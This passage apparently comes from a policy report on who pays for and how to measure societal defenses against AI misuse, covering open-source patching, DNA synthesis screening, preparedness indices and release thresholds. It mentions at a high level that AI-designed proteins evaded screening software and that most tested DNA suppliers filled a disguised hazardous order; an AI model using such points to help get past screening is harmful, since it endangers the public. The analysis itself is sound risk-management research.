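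Stenberg had tried milder measures first. According to LWN, he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed bounties for giving people "too strong incentives" to invent problems.

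This experience shows a risk of paying for defense through bounties. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend bounties that cover more than technology companies' products. But a bounty pays the person who finds a flaw, so when AI makes flaws easy to find, bounties can bring in more reports without paying anyone to check them.

Many AI-assisted reports are useful. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred that had led to corrections. But his team has to check good and bad reports alike. In May 2026 the curl developers described checking five suspected vulnerabilities. They confirmed one, three were false alarms, and the fifth was an ordinary bug.

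Mozilla found that AI-generated reports of flaws improved greatly within a few months, but its staff worked long days to fix the real flaws. Volunteers can't easily put in those hours. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports of flaws found with Claude Mythos Preview.

AI companies did not put these flaws in the software, and users benefit when someone finds them. The externality comes from the pace, because the companies decide how quickly to search for flaws and when to release models that can exploit them, and maintainers have to fix them on that schedule.

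OpenAI has tried to take on more of the repair work. In its Patch the Planet program, run with the security company Trail of Bits, specialists reproduce the flaws, remove duplicates and test fixes before maintainers see them. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reports that by October 25 the program had 1,995 findings in 68 projects and had written 679 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 466.

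Maintainers still need to check donated patches. Trail of Bits examined more than 130 changes that projects had already adopted and found 21 regressions, cases where a change broke something that had worked before. None broke a security protection, according to the company's own review.

### DNA suppliers and health agencies

DNA suppliers bear the costs of screening, including software, staff time and the revenue lost on refused orders. A Belfer Center paper recommends that the law require screening of all synthetic orders longer than 50 nucleotides, including private ones, with customer checks and mandatory reporting. This would put most of the work on DNA companies, so the AI executives who signed June's open letter were asking for a law under which another industry would make their models safer. The DNA company leaders who signed also had a reason to want it, since competitors could no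 longer save money by skipping the checks.

Taxpayers fund much of the work on vaccines, outbreak monitoring and stockpiles, and the sums are large. The mRNA projects that the US government wound down in 2025 were worth nearly $500 million. Hospitals and health workers would also bear some of the burden in an outbreak, including the risk of infection.

### What AI companies have contributed

AI companies have begun to pay for some defenses, mostly by giving defenders access to their own models.

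| Contributor | Amount | Form | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | $10 million | Model credits | Cyber defenders |
| Seven companies, March 2026 | $12.5 million | Grants | Open-source security |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Up to $100 million | Model credits | Project Glasswing and additional participants |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | $4 million | Donations | Open-source security organizations |
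| OpenAI Foundation, June 2026 | More than $130 million | Grants, not yet final in June | AI resilience organizations |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | $35 million | Model credits | Organizations that help secure open-source software |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | $1 billion | Subsidized access for six months | Essential services |

The seven companies in March included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to It's FOSS's *Anthropic Just Handed Apache $1.5M to Secure the Open Source Stack*. The article notes that such gifts tend to go to established foundations while many small but important projects struggle. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's $4 million consisted of $2.5 million shared by two open-source security organizations, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation.

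Excluding its share of the March pool, about 97% of what Anthropic has promised is credits. A credit probably costs the company less than its face value, because prices normally include a profit margin. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that a user sends and $125 per million that the model writes. Credits can also turn recipients into customers. Anthropic benefits from the repairs as well, since it acknowledges that the projects it scanned underpin "much of our own infrastructure."

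Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) recognizes that volunteers may lack the resources or people to defend their projects. Anthropic's $35 million fund will support patching, automated repair and designs that resist whole classes of attack. This is closer to what maintainers need than another search for flaws, but recipients still have to find people to do the work.

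OpenAI's support for cyber defense began with a $1 million grant program, to which it added the $10 million in credits, according to Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services* (2026) lists water, electricity, local governments, nonprofits and banks among the beneficiaries of its later $1 billion commitment, which will start in the United States. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) adds that OpenAI will offer training and technical help. Exame emphasizes that OpenAI is offering access to its tools rather than money. A water company that comes to depend on the tools may have to start paying for them when the six months end.

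In biosecurity, OpenAI gives vetted developers access to its GPT-Rosalind model, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. OpenAI also led a $15 million funding round for Red Queen Bio, a startup that works against AI-enabled biological weapons, according to The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025). OpenAI may profit from this investment.

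The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about 26% of OpenAI, has made the largest pledge, $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience, but has not said how it will divide the money. In March, Taylor (2026) wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year across all its programs. About two months later, Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million for AI resilience. Only part of that money will go to the defenses discussed here, because the program also covers the safety of AI models and their effects on young people.

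The amount the OpenAI Foundation has paid out is harder to establish. One known resilience grant gives SecureBio $17.2 million to expand a system that looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. On October 1 the foundation's website still linked to Zaremba's essay as its latest news on AI resilience. By then the foundation had announced more than $125 million in grants for life-science data (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026, *Public Data for Health*).

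### Comparing contributions with costs

OpenAI spent $1.2 million searching the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and preparing patches for the 948 potential issues it found. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) takes these figures from TechCrunch. That is about $1,270 per issue. At the same price, finding and drafting patches for the 5,087 open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by November would cost about $6.4 million, or 5% of the credits Anthropic has promised. Prices will differ between companies and projects, but the credits should cover far more searching than maintainers can keep up with.

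Human work has to be paid for in cash. Suppose, as an invented example, that each report takes a maintainer one working day, worth $800. Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day between May and November. At that rate, handling a year of reports would cost about $6.1 million and occupy about 35 people full time. Anthropic's $4 million in donations would cover about eight months if all of it went to this work.

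The Apache Software Foundation aims to raise $10 million for an AI initiative that will run for at least three years. The initiative began with $1.75 million, of which $1.5 million came from Anthropic and the rest from Alpha-Omega.

Anthropic and OpenAI spend billions on computing and could easily afford the repairs in this example, so cost alone doesn't explain why they have mostly given credits. Hiring maintainers takes longer than giving out credits, and someone who knows an old program well may not want a full-time job maintaining it.

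### How much developers should pay

One advantage of resilience, according to Kapoor and Narayanan, is that it "does not impose costs on AI companies." They consider Project Glasswing and OpenAI's grants important but insufficient, and want governments to invest much more. They object to placing the burden of misuse on companies that make useful tools, because the attackers cause the harm. These defenses also protect against threats that don't involve AI, since a patch stops an attacker who has never used it, and SecureBio's monitoring could detect a natural outbreak.

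Other industries rely on public services too. Shops do not pay the police for each burglary, and companies that sell flammable goods call the same fire service as everyone else. Zaremba makes a related comparison to how societies learned to live with fire and electricity through fire departments, hydrants, building codes and independent testing.

These are good reasons for taxpayers to fund much of the defense. But in some of Zaremba's examples, the people who create the danger pay for some of the protection. A building code makes the builder pay for fire-resistant materials, and a wiring code makes the owner pay for circuit breakers, even though the city also has a fire department.

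The cost of a defense could be divided in the same way as the cost of the quarry's road. The quarry should pay only for the extra wear it causes, because villagers also use the road and weather would damage it anyway. In the running example, the defense prevents 80 units of harm without the release and 240 with it. If the defense's cost rises in proportion to the harm it prevents, the release is responsible for two-thirds of the new total, but if the cost stays the same, the release adds nothing to it.

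Open-source maintenance is clearly in the first category, since more reports mean more work. DNA screening is less clear. A new model doesn't automatically bring a supplier more orders to check, but suppliers did have to update their software after Wittmann and colleagues showed that AI-designed proteins could evade it.

### Four ways to make developers pay

Under liability, a developer would compensate people harmed by misuse of its model. If it had to pay for all the harm its release added, it would owe 40 units a year while the 80% defense worked and 200 if the defense ended, so it would have reason to spend up to 160 units a year to keep the defense going. The main objection is that victims may not be able to prove which model an attacker used, or that the attacker needed a model at all. If victims could prove their claims in only one case in ten, the developer would expect to pay 4 units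 a year instead of 40. Developers would also object to paying for crimes that other people chose to commit.

The argument for compulsory insurance is that a catastrophe could cost more than a developer owns. An insurer would also have reason to check whether the defense still worked, and to raise the developer's premium if it did not. But insurers set prices largely from past claims, and few of those would help them price the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic. They might also refuse to cover the largest losses. And a developer can stop buying insurance or go bankrupt while people keep using the weights it published.

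A levy would collect money from all developers and pass it to maintainers, screening programs and health agencies. Nobody would have to trace an attack to a particular model, and the money could support defenses before anything went wrong. But it would be hard to decide what to charge for. A levy on revenue would raise little from a company that gives its weights away, even though open-weight releases depend most on public defenses. A country could not easily collect from developers abroad, and a government could cut its own spending on defenses as the levy came in, leaving them no better funded.

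The fourth remedy is to make funding a condition of release. A regulator could let a developer count a defense only if the developer paid its share of the upkeep for as long as the estimate relied on that defense. A developer that wanted to publish weights and count a defense for five years would have to set aside five years of funding before release. This remedy addresses the externality most directly, because a developer could either pay for the defense or have the regulator judge the release as if the defense did not exist.

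Critics could reasonably say that such a rule would let rich companies pay for a release that smaller ones could not afford. Funding also takes time to produce protection, as the maintainers' backlog shows, so the regulator would have to check both that the developer had paid and that the defense worked.

Direct payments can also make defenders dependent on the companies they are supposed to check. SecureBio tested OpenAI's gpt-oss before its release and now has the OpenAI Foundation's grant. SecureBio says the grant will not influence what it says about any company's models and that the Foundation agrees. This commitment is sensible, but outsiders cannot easily verify it. An independent fund that collected the money and chose the recipients would reduce the problem, whether the money came from a levy or from conditions on release.

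## Measuring readiness: a trial on Australia and lessons from health and industrial safety

A regulator that lets a developer count a defense needs to know how well the defense works, no matter who pays for it. The running example assumes a defense that stops 80% of attempts, but a real estimate needs a measured figure. Analysts could look for one by scoring a whole country's preparedness or by testing a particular defense. Chemical engineers face a similar problem and have rules for which safeguards may lower a risk estimate.

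### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to assess how well a country could withstand AI misuse. They argue that tests of a model alone predict risk poorly, because harm also depends on the society where people use the model.

The framework borrows from research on natural disasters and critical infrastructure. Nobody can observe resilience directly, so analysts define the qualities that should produce it and then choose measurable indicators for each one. Gandhi and colleagues use three categories:

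- **Vulnerability** covers background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm, such as a weak health system or heavy reliance on online services.
- **Coping capacity** covers the resources for responding to a shock and recovering in its immediate aftermath, such as emergency services and stockpiles of medicine.
- **Adaptive capacity** covers policies and other measures that reduce a risk, or prepare for it, over the medium to long term. Training more security specialists is one example, and requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders is another.

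Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if society did not respond meaningfully. This is close to the harm in the running example's "no defense" case, which an analyst needs before crediting any defenses. They decided it would be too hard to measure, and as a result the categories they chose can overlap. For example, hospital beds count under vulnerability, but hospitals are also part of the response to an outbreak.

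### The trial on Australia

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia because they knew its AI policy and expected to find public data. They drew on government publications, academic studies and international indices. The table gives some of their indicators and what they found.

| Category | Indicator | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, cyber | Businesses with 10 or more employees that had a cyber incident | 30.5%, compared with an average of 19.5% in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries |
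| Vulnerability, biological | Hospital beds per 1,000 people | 2.5, compared with an OECD average of 4.6 |
| Coping capacity, cyber | Security professionals, estimated from software developers on GitHub | 1.8 million developers, 19th in the world |
| Coping capacity, cyber | Patch adoption rates | No figure |
| Coping capacity, biological | Health supply chain, including stockpiles | 61.1 out of 100, 15th in the world |
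| Adaptive capacity, cyber | Government bodies that met required security practices | 15% in 2024 |
| Adaptive capacity, biological | Rules on screening DNA orders | No requirement to screen before sale |

The trial identified four areas where Australia could improve: medical stockpiles and supply chains, screening and training for chemical and biological threats, security practices across government, and the cybersecurity workforce. These findings can help a government decide where to spend money.

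The evidence for the Australian trial is uneven. For biological risk, the researchers could use detailed scores from the Global Health Security Index, which rates countries' readiness for epidemics, but they found no equivalent for cybersecurity. To assess training for chemical and biological emergencies, they relied partly on a survey in which two of six Queensland hospitals had held such training in the past year. One entry is a B-minus from "CLAUDE", presumably Anthropic's model, for how Australia's response plan compares with a NATO standard.

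Some of the numbers are also hard to interpret. Australian businesses may report more cyber incidents because criminals attack them more often, or because they are better at noticing attacks. A count of GitHub developers includes many people who know little about security. Patch adoption would be the most direct evidence of how much credit to give patching, but the Australian results don't include a figure for it.

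Gandhi and colleagues did not calculate an overall score. They would have needed either a definition of adequate resilience or comparable figures for other countries to say whether Australia is resilient enough, and they had neither. Many of their sources were rankings, which show only how a country compares with others. For example, the Global Health Security Index ranks Australia second in the world for its oversight of research that could be misused, with a score of only 50 out of 100. A country can rank near the top and still not require DNA suppliers to screen orders.

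Indicators can also conflict. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, places Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, yet only 15% of government bodies met the required practices. An overall score would need a weight for each indicator, but there is little evidence for choosing the weights because few countries have experienced the shocks that the framework is meant to predict.

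Despite these limits, Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could use such assessments in release decisions. A model with some hacking ability might be a lower priority in a country that is resilient to cyberattacks, and a developer might make a model refuse more requests where resilience is low. This is difficult because an attacker can use a model in one country to harm people in another, so the developer would need to consider the victims' country, which it usually can't predict. The developer of an open-weight model would have to consider the least prepared countries, since attackers could use it against any target. Gandhi and colleagues recommend treating the results as a preliminary input to a wider assessment.

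### How a preparedness score performed in a pandemic

We can check the biological scores against the COVID-19 pandemic. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index in October 2019, just before the pandemic began. They scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on preventing, detecting and responding to outbreaks, on their health systems, on compliance with international norms, and on wider political and social risks. The United States came first with 83.5, the United Kingdom second with 77.9, and the average was about 40.

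Early studies found that these scores were poor predictors. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, compared 36 OECD countries on cases, deaths, recoveries and tests up to May 15, 2020. The United States came 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th. New Zealand, which had ranked 35th in the world on the Index, came first.

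Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, also tested a voluntary evaluation run through the World Health Organization (WHO). Scores on the index and the evaluation had a correlation of 0.82, but neither predicted COVID-19 deaths per million up to July 1, 2020. The share of people aged 65 or over was a much better predictor, with each additional percentage point associated with about 10% more deaths. The correlation between the scores shows that experts had similar ideas about preparedness, but it doesn't show that those ideas were right.

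These early comparisons had serious problems. A country that tests more people finds more cases and deaths, so good surveillance can make its record look worse. The virus also reached countries at different times. Some of the data were wrong, since the figures that Abbey and colleagues used imply that 124% of New Zealand's patients had recovered. The results also depended on the date of the comparison. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among major EU countries and the UK, higher scores went with higher death rates early in the pandemic. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates.

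Later studies tried to correct for missing deaths and for age. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, covered 183 countries. They used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years, which do not depend on whether a doctor recorded COVID-19 as the cause. They then compared these with the deaths each country would have had if people of every age had died at the American rate:

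mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ sum over age groups of (US COVID-19 death rate at that age × number of people of that age)

A mortality ratio of 2 means that a country had twice as many deaths as its age structure would suggest. Before the age adjustment, higher Index scores were weakly correlated with more excess deaths (0.11). Afterwards, the correlation was −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to have lower mortality. When Ledesma and colleagues also accounted for national income, each additional 5 points on the Index went with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower (the global average was 1.79).

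This is real but limited support for the Index. A correlation of −0.39 means that the scores account for about 15% of the variation between countries. The result also disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues replaced the excess-death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation with those from WHO or *The Economist*, which they note rely more heavily on reported deaths. According to an announcement on the GHS Index website, some of the researchers worked for NTI, which helped create the Index.

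Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, reached a different conclusion with estimates from the same institute. They separated infection rates from the share of infected people who died, and adjusted for factors such as age, income, altitude and season. Neither outcome was meaningfully associated with the preparedness scores. Trust, particularly in other people, was a better predictor. There might have been 40% fewer infections worldwide if people in every country had trusted each other at least as much as people in Denmark do, assuming that trust itself caused the difference.

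The association may also partly reflect how wealthy and well governed countries are. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that higher scores were associated with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 across 59 countries. Within advanced economies and within emerging economies, the association was weaker and no longer statistically significant in most years. Splitting the countries into two groups makes any association harder to detect, but the result still suggests caution about comparing two rich countries by their scores.

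An individual country can depart far from the average. The United States had the highest Index score, but Ledesma and colleagues ranked its mortality ratio 41st of 57 high-income countries. They blame policies that varied by state, early rules that slowed the use of diagnostic tests, and inconsistent public messages. Their strongest predictors of lower mortality concerned government effectiveness and social conditions. The indicators for medical countermeasures and for practicing response plans, which are closer to the defenses a developer might want to credit, had no clear association with mortality after the researchers accounted for income.

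A developer should not convert a country's score into a share of harm prevented. A score can show which defenses are missing, as it did in the Australian trial, but even a carefully designed score did not predict which rich countries would cope well with the next pandemic.

### Testing defenses directly

Direct tests measure how a defense performs when someone needs it. For patching, analysts can measure how long organizations take to fix flaws that attackers are already exploiting, which CISA lists in a public catalog. Using this catalog avoids the problem of inflated severity ratings, because attackers have exploited every flaw on it.

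An average patch time that covers only finished repairs, as Anthropic's two-week figure for open-source maintainers presumably did, is misleading because it leaves out the slowest cases. While most flaws are still unfixed, nobody can know the median time either. A better measure would take every flaw reported at least 90 days ago and give the share that maintainers had fixed, and the share of users who had installed the fix, within 7, 30 and 90 days.

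The typical patch time can also hide computers that stay unpatched for much longer. Suppose two hospital networks each have 1,000 computers and both patch half of them within 10 days. One finishes the rest by day 20, while the other leaves 50 computers unpatched for a year. Both have the same median, but an intruder who needs only one way in has a year to attack the second network. A 10-day patch time is short only compared with how long attackers used to need. In Epoch AI's test, GLM-5.3 built its attacks on Firefox in less than two days.

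Patch times do not cover flaws that only attackers know about or computers that their owners have forgotten. Records from before a model's release also can't show how organizations will cope if the model greatly increases the number of flaws to fix.

Researchers can test DNA suppliers by posing as attackers and placing orders that the suppliers should refuse. In the 2024 test, 36 of 38 suppliers filled such an order. The test covered the whole process, including the staff who decide what to do about a flagged order. A questionnaire asking suppliers whether they screen could not have revealed these failures. But the result depends on how the order was disguised and on the software that suppliers had at the time, and the sample was small. If the 38 were a random selection, the true share of suppliers that would stop the order could be anywhere from below 1% to about 18%.

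Exercises can test how quickly a country responds to an outbreak. Organizers might give health agencies samples of a fictional disease and time how long they take to identify it, alert hospitals, and deliver doses to a clinic. An analyst who knows how fast infections double could estimate the harm from a delay measured in days, but not from a 10-point gap on an index.

Real outbreaks provide timings too, but they are harder to compare. Haider and colleagues measured how quickly countries found their first COVID-19 case. The median was 26 days from the end of 2019 for the best-prepared group and 27 for the worst-prepared, which included only two countries. The number of infected travelers likely to arrive from China explained most of the differences between countries. An exercise can remove this difference in exposure by giving every country the same outbreak on the same day.

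The main weakness of exercises is that the public does not take part. Organizers can't easily test whether frightened people would stay home or accept a new vaccine, yet trust was one of the best predictors in the study by Bollyky and colleagues. Officials may also perform better when they know the date of an exercise and have nothing else to do.

To estimate marginal risk, testers should run each of these tests with and without giving the attacker the new model. They could then see, for example, whether the model shortens the time needed to attack a fresh patch or helps a novice get an order past a supplier's staff.

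### How chemical plants decide which safeguards count

Layer of protection analysis helps chemical companies judge whether a plant has enough safeguards against a particular accident. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), described the method in a 2001 book, and AIChE says it has become much more popular since. After a team has identified a dangerous scenario, engineers take one cause and one consequence at a time and check whether the safeguards between them reduce the risk to a level the company tolerates, according to AIChE's *LOPA*.

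The calculation is a product:

accidents per year = how often the cause occurs per year × chance that safeguard 1 fails × chance that safeguard 2 fails × …

GE's *Safeguards and IPLs*, a software manual, gives the example of a tank that separates liquid from high-pressure gas. If the liquid runs too low, the gas can escape into other equipment and rupture it. A controller normally closes a valve in time, and a separate alarm detects the low level if the controller fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the controller fails once in 10 years and the alarm fails one time in 10. A rupture would happen about once in 100 years. If the company tolerates only one rupture in 1,000 years, it needs another safeguard that fails no more than one time in 10.

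Engineers may include a safeguard in this product only if it passes four tests. iFactory's *LOPA Layer of Protection Analysis for Oil and Gas Facilities*, a vendor's guide, says that all four are necessary:

- **Specific:** it detects or prevents the particular accident under analysis.
- **Independent:** it still works when the original cause has occurred and when other safeguards have failed.
- **Dependable:** it works at least nine times out of ten when needed.
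- **Auditable:** someone can inspect or test it to confirm that it works.

GE's alarm passes because it monitors the right tank, has its own connections and hardware, is available at least 90% of the time, and is easy to inspect. Primatech, a process safety company, warns that the same safeguard may qualify for one scenario but not for another, and that mistakes are common.

Community emergency response, such as evacuating nearby streets or sending in firefighters, usually earns no credit because it begins after the chemicals have escaped, and its success depends on the weather, traffic, and whether residents hear and follow the warning. Companies still plan with local emergency services, but they don't use those services to justify a less safe plant. The defenses AI developers rely on are often more like the fire service than the alarm, because other people run them and some start working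 only after an attack.

The table applies the four tests to the three main defenses.

| Test | Patching | Synthesis screening | Medical countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Yes for a known flaw, no for an unknown one | Yes for attacks that need synthetic DNA | Yes for the disease they target |
| Independent | Doubtful, since models can turn published fixes into attacks | Doubtful, since AI design tools can disguise dangerous proteins | Doubtful, since a model could help attackers choose another pathogen |
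| Dependable | No for open-source software, where most flaws that Anthropic reported remain unfixed | No, judging by the 2024 test | Possibly for stockpiles, not for vaccines still to be developed |
| Auditable | Partly, since fixes are easier to check than installation | Partly, since suppliers can take blinded tests but tests of staff decisions are new | Partly, since officials can count doses but need exercises to measure delivery |
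| Credit now | Only for a known flaw on systems where someone has confirmed the fix | None against a determined buyer | At most for a stockpile against a named disease |

Independence is the hardest test for all three defenses because the model that increases the threat may also weaken the defense. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) describes a similar problem in engineering, where safeguards are separate except for a common supply of electricity, air or cooling water. If two safeguards each fail one time in 10 and their failures are unrelated, both fail one time in 100. If half of each safeguard's failures come from the same faulty power supply, both fail about five times in 100. A capable model could be a similar shared weakness if it helped an attacker both disguise a DNA order and choose a pathogen that existing vaccines can't stop.

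Engineers usually confirm during the analysis that a safeguard is effective and independent, but according to *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals*, they often don't consider how to audit it until someone has to do the audit. A developer could avoid this by specifying before release who will test each credited defense and how often.

The four tests may be too strict for AI. Read strictly, the dependability test rules out the defense in the running example because it stops only 80% of attempts, so the marginal risk stays at 200 units a year instead of falling to 40. A defense that stops 90% qualifies and cuts the risk to 20. A small improvement near the cutoff would greatly change the estimate, even though it would hardly change the actual harm. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* describes a similar problem in chemical plants,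 where ignoring a partly dependent safeguard makes the estimate too pessimistic and treating it as fully independent can make it too optimistic. An analyst could use the tests to decide how much evidence to demand, then credit the defense with the risk reduction that direct testing supports.

The tests are too lenient in another respect. An engineer can use a valve's average failure rate because that rate doesn't depend on whether someone wants an accident. But an attacker looks for the weakest point, for example by shopping around for a DNA supplier that doesn't screen. For AI misuse, the 90% standard should apply to the share of attempts stopped when skilled testers use the new model and target the weakest point they can find.

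## Whether release thresholds should rise as defenses improve

A defense that does well in direct tests lowers the risk of releasing a given model. If the defense improves, a developer can leave its release threshold unchanged, so the public keeps the extra safety, or raise the threshold and release more capable models at the same estimated risk. The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 allows the second choice because it defines the threshold partly by how much harm a society can absorb.

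### A threshold that depends on society

Tse and colleagues analyze an open-weight release along four dimensions. One is the deployment environment, which covers where and how people run the model, including the laws and oversight that apply. A company that hosts a model can enforce the same rules everywhere, but downloaded weights may end up in a hospital, in a bank or on a hobbyist's computer.

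The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause the harm. For misuse, the framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. These groups can help each other. For example, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, which ordinary users can run without special skill.

Enabling capabilities are the abilities that a harmful plan depends on, especially those it would fail without. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues want developers to measure what a well-resourced actor could get the model to do by retraining it, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss.

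The fourth dimension, societal resilience, is a society's capacity to withstand and recover from the harm. The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and the release crosses the threshold when together they "outpace what R can absorb," where R is resilience. If resilience improves, a model that is too dangerous to release one year could be acceptable the next.

Tse and colleagues say, however, that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because more people can modify it and nobody can monitor them all. They add that developers might be able to raise the capability threshold over time if the open-source community becomes good at spotting threats.

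The framework's weak point is that resilience is a matter of opinion. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" across the four dimensions and suggest considering factors such as public education about misinformation, cybersecurity infrastructure and mandatory checks on DNA orders. They give no unit for resilience and no scale for comparing it with the other three dimensions. Two experts could disagree about whether a release crosses the threshold in the same country, and the framework would not resolve their disagreement. Z.ai would also be judging for itself whether society is resilient enough for it to release its own models.

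### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues distinguish risk thresholds from capability thresholds in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. A capability threshold is an ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that requires extra safety measures once a model has it.

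Capabilities are much easier to test than risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that level to help set capability thresholds, and then base their decisions mainly on those thresholds.

In the running example, the second step is a simple calculation:

largest acceptable uplift = tolerable risk ÷ (attempts × harm × share of attempts that get past defenses)

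Suppose the tolerable risk is 40 units of harm a year, attackers make 10 attempts a year, and each success causes 1,000 units of harm. If the defense stops 80% of attempts that would otherwise succeed, a release can add up to 40 ÷ (10 × 1,000 × 0.2), or 2 percentage points, to attackers' chance of success before the defense acts. If the defense improves to 90%, this capability threshold doubles to 4 points, while the risk threshold stays at 40 units.

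The main argument for letting capability thresholds rise is that a model's abilities are dangerous only because of the harm they could lead to, and better defenses prevent some of that harm. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies tend to ask whether a capability could cause large-scale harm without asking how likely that is. This can make thresholds too strict if, for instance, society strengthens its defenses. Scientists and software maintainers would then go without useful models. Crediting defenses would also give developers a reason to help pay for them, although developers that paid nothing would get the same credit.

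Raising the threshold also affects how much the public benefits from the better defense. With the 80% defense and the original model, total harm in the example is 60 units a year, including harm that would happen without AI. If the defense improves to 90% and nothing else changes, total harm falls to 30. If the developer uses the improvement to release a model with 4 points of uplift, total harm is 50. The public is still better off than before, but the more capable model cancels two-thirds of the reduction in harm.

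If the defense later falls back to 80%, that model's marginal risk becomes 80 units, twice the limit, and total harm rises to 100. If the model's weights were open, the developer could not undo this.

A high threshold also requires measuring the defense very accurately. The table shows what happens if the defense is five percentage points weaker than the developer thought.

| Share of attempts the developer thinks the defense stops | Largest uplift allowed | Marginal risk if the defense is 5 points weaker |
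|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 points | 50 |
| 90% | 4 points | 60 |
| 95% | 8 points | 80 |
| 99% | 40 points | 240 |

The intended risk is 40 units in every row. The same error in measuring a defense adds much more risk when the defense seems nearly perfect, because the developer has relied on that defense to allow a much more capable model. Analysts can rarely measure a defense to within five points, and the 2024 test of DNA suppliers left much more uncertainty than that.

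### What current policies count

Most company policies rely on capability thresholds. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, some companies, such as Meta, stop a release or further development when a model reaches a threshold. Others, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, require stronger safeguards at each higher threshold. These policies give little guidance on how much society's defenses should move the thresholds.

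CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) as a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter asks companies to define risk levels in advance, leave a safety margin, and decide whether the risk is acceptable before they go ahead. It lists the balance between offense and defense as a factor in risk, so companies may consider outside defenses. It does not specify how much those defenses should count.

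The Code is stricter about comparisons with other models. A company can do less assessment if its model is at least as safe as a reference model. But the company must know the reference model well and have no good reason to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable, so it could not easily use a rival's recklessly released model as the reference.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats outside defenses differently in different fields. Its "High" threshold in biology compares a novice who has the model with one who has only the tools available in 2021. Because that date is fixed, newer models from OpenAI or its rivals don't raise the baseline. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a "Critical" model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under that definition, a model with Astra's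 abilities might no longer qualify as Critical if well-protected systems became much harder to break into, even though OpenAI had not changed its policy.

The Decoder reported that OpenAI's policy also lets it adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not increase. OpenAI promises to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival. In May, OpenAI (2026) said in a separate document on how it meets new laws that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework after the attack on Hugging Face and its assessment of Astra.

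Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once had a similar provision. The company said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards, because it would then be adding little to the risk. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company had dropped a pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to give defenders time, it set no target for their progress.

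The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It says the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

These company policies are more explicit about rivals' releases than about society's defenses. Both can make a new model's marginal risk look smaller. Better defenses do this by making the world safer, but a rival's dangerous model does it by making the world less safe already, so that another model adds less risk.

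### Small risks that add up

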